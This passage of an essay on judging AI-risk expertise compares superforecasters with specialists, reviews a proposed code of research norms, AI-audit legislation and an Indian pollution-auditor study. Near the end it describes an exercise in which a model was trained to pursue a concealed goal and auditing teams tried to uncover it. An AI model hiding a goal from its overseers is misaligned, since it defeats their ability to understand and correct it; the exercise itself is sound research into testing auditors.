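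The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did on both subjects, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The two groups of specialists were different, so the pattern may be a coincidence. But it is a reason not to treat the AI result as proof that AI specialists forecast better in general.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe. It found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any of the long-range risks.

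This is weaker than it may sound. A zero correlation means that accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar answers about extinction, so knowing who was accurate doesn't tell us which answer to prefer. It doesn't show that accurate forecasters are poor judges of extinction. The test also did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, on which forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent score almost the same.

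That difficulty is much worse for extinction itself. Suppose a listener thinks two groups are equally likely to be right about AI: the specialists, who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the superforecasters, who put it at 0.38 per cent. If humanity reaches 2100, the listener should favour the superforecasters by 99.62 to 97, the probabilities the two groups gave to survival, or about 51 to 49. Eighty years of survival would barely help the listener choose between them, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

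Short-range accuracy does tell us something about particular steps. Many superforecasters doubted in 2022 that AI would become very powerful this century, and results since then count against that doubt. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in another survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores on AI tests. So results on those tests bear on when powerful AI will arrive.

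Testable forecasts of AI progress bear much less on what happens after powerful AI arrives. When asked to suppose that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters more than quadrupled their median estimate of extinction from AI, but only to about 1 per cent, still a third of the specialists' estimate. If that answer is a fair guide, faster progress should narrow the gap between the two groups but not close it.

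More questions close in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and specialists put it at 9 per cent. The organisers couldn't find a measurement for this question that everyone would accept, so they chose the word of a recognised authority instead.

### Rules in place of reputations

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that would replace some reliance on reputation with checks. Its author, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, coded ten alignment papers against a list of good practices. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an attack by another team on its main claim. With so small a sample, the true proportion with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also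 did the coding alone, so it has not been independently checked, although he plans a larger sample with a second coder.

Navaie's code has eight principles, and it demands more of a claim when more depends on it. A researcher with an early idea need only label it as conjecture, disclose any conflict of interest and list what is uncertain. A claim that a company will use to justify releasing a system needs, among other things, an independent attempt to refute it. Where publishing details would help people misuse a system, the researchers may restrict them to trusted outsiders, but a named committee must approve this and record its reasons. Navaie expects people to comply only superficially, so he adds spot checks and has claims chosen at random for attempted replication.

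He says the code is meant to make papers auditable, not to certify them. A paper that follows the code may still be wrong, but other people can find out where. In METR's terms, the code would preserve the chain.

Raters who scored eight papers by the code agreed fairly closely (kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that different people can apply it in much the same way. Nobody has yet shown that papers with high scores hold up better than papers with low ones. Until someone does, a high score could become another mark of status.

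For subjects with little evidence, Navaie suggests first asking experts questions with known answers, then giving more weight to those who do well. This is sensible in principle, and the Australian workshops gave good reason to prefer it to weighting people by their standing. But in the persuasion tournament, accuracy on known questions had almost no relation to estimates of extinction, so weighting people by accuracy would have barely changed the group's answer.

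American state legislators have tried to establish independent auditing of AI companies. A Californian bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report them for misconduct. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in 2025, would have made the largest developers hire an independent auditor every year. The version the governor signed that December instead makes them publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Another Californian bill, SB 813, would originally have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm.

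To enrol, an auditor must pay a fee and provide some information, but doesn't have to show that their past audits found the faults that were there. A list of AI auditors could therefore give them standing before they are competent, as the British medical register did for doctors. The certificates in SB 813 would have gone further, because they would have had legal value even if the certifier couldn't recognise a dangerous system.

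An auditor also needs to know what to look for. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats a system as safe if it avoids harms such as discrimination in ordinary use, while the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. Wang points out that a system could pass either test and fail the other. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

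Laws that require audits don't necessarily produce them, either. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law leaves employers considerable freedom to decide whether it covers them, so some of the others may have complied.

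The best evidence on what makes auditors reliable comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and colleagues studied private auditors who were paid by the factories whose pollution they measured. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The auditors improved without better training or new licences, which suggests that they were already competent and that the old arrangement had rewarded them for misreporting.

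METR's position with OpenAI is better in some respects than that of the old Gujarat auditors, since METR reported embarrassing results. But OpenAI decided what METR could see and had legal power over what METR published, so a reader has to trust both to act in good faith.

Gujarat's inspectors could take a second reading from the same chimney. An AI auditor can be tested in a similar way, by building a system with a known fault and hiding the fault from the auditor. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and gave it to four teams to investigate. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. The exercise tested competence directly, whereas a register of enrolled auditors would have listed all four teams alike. It also supports Eyal's view that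 competence depends on the resources people have as well as on what they know.
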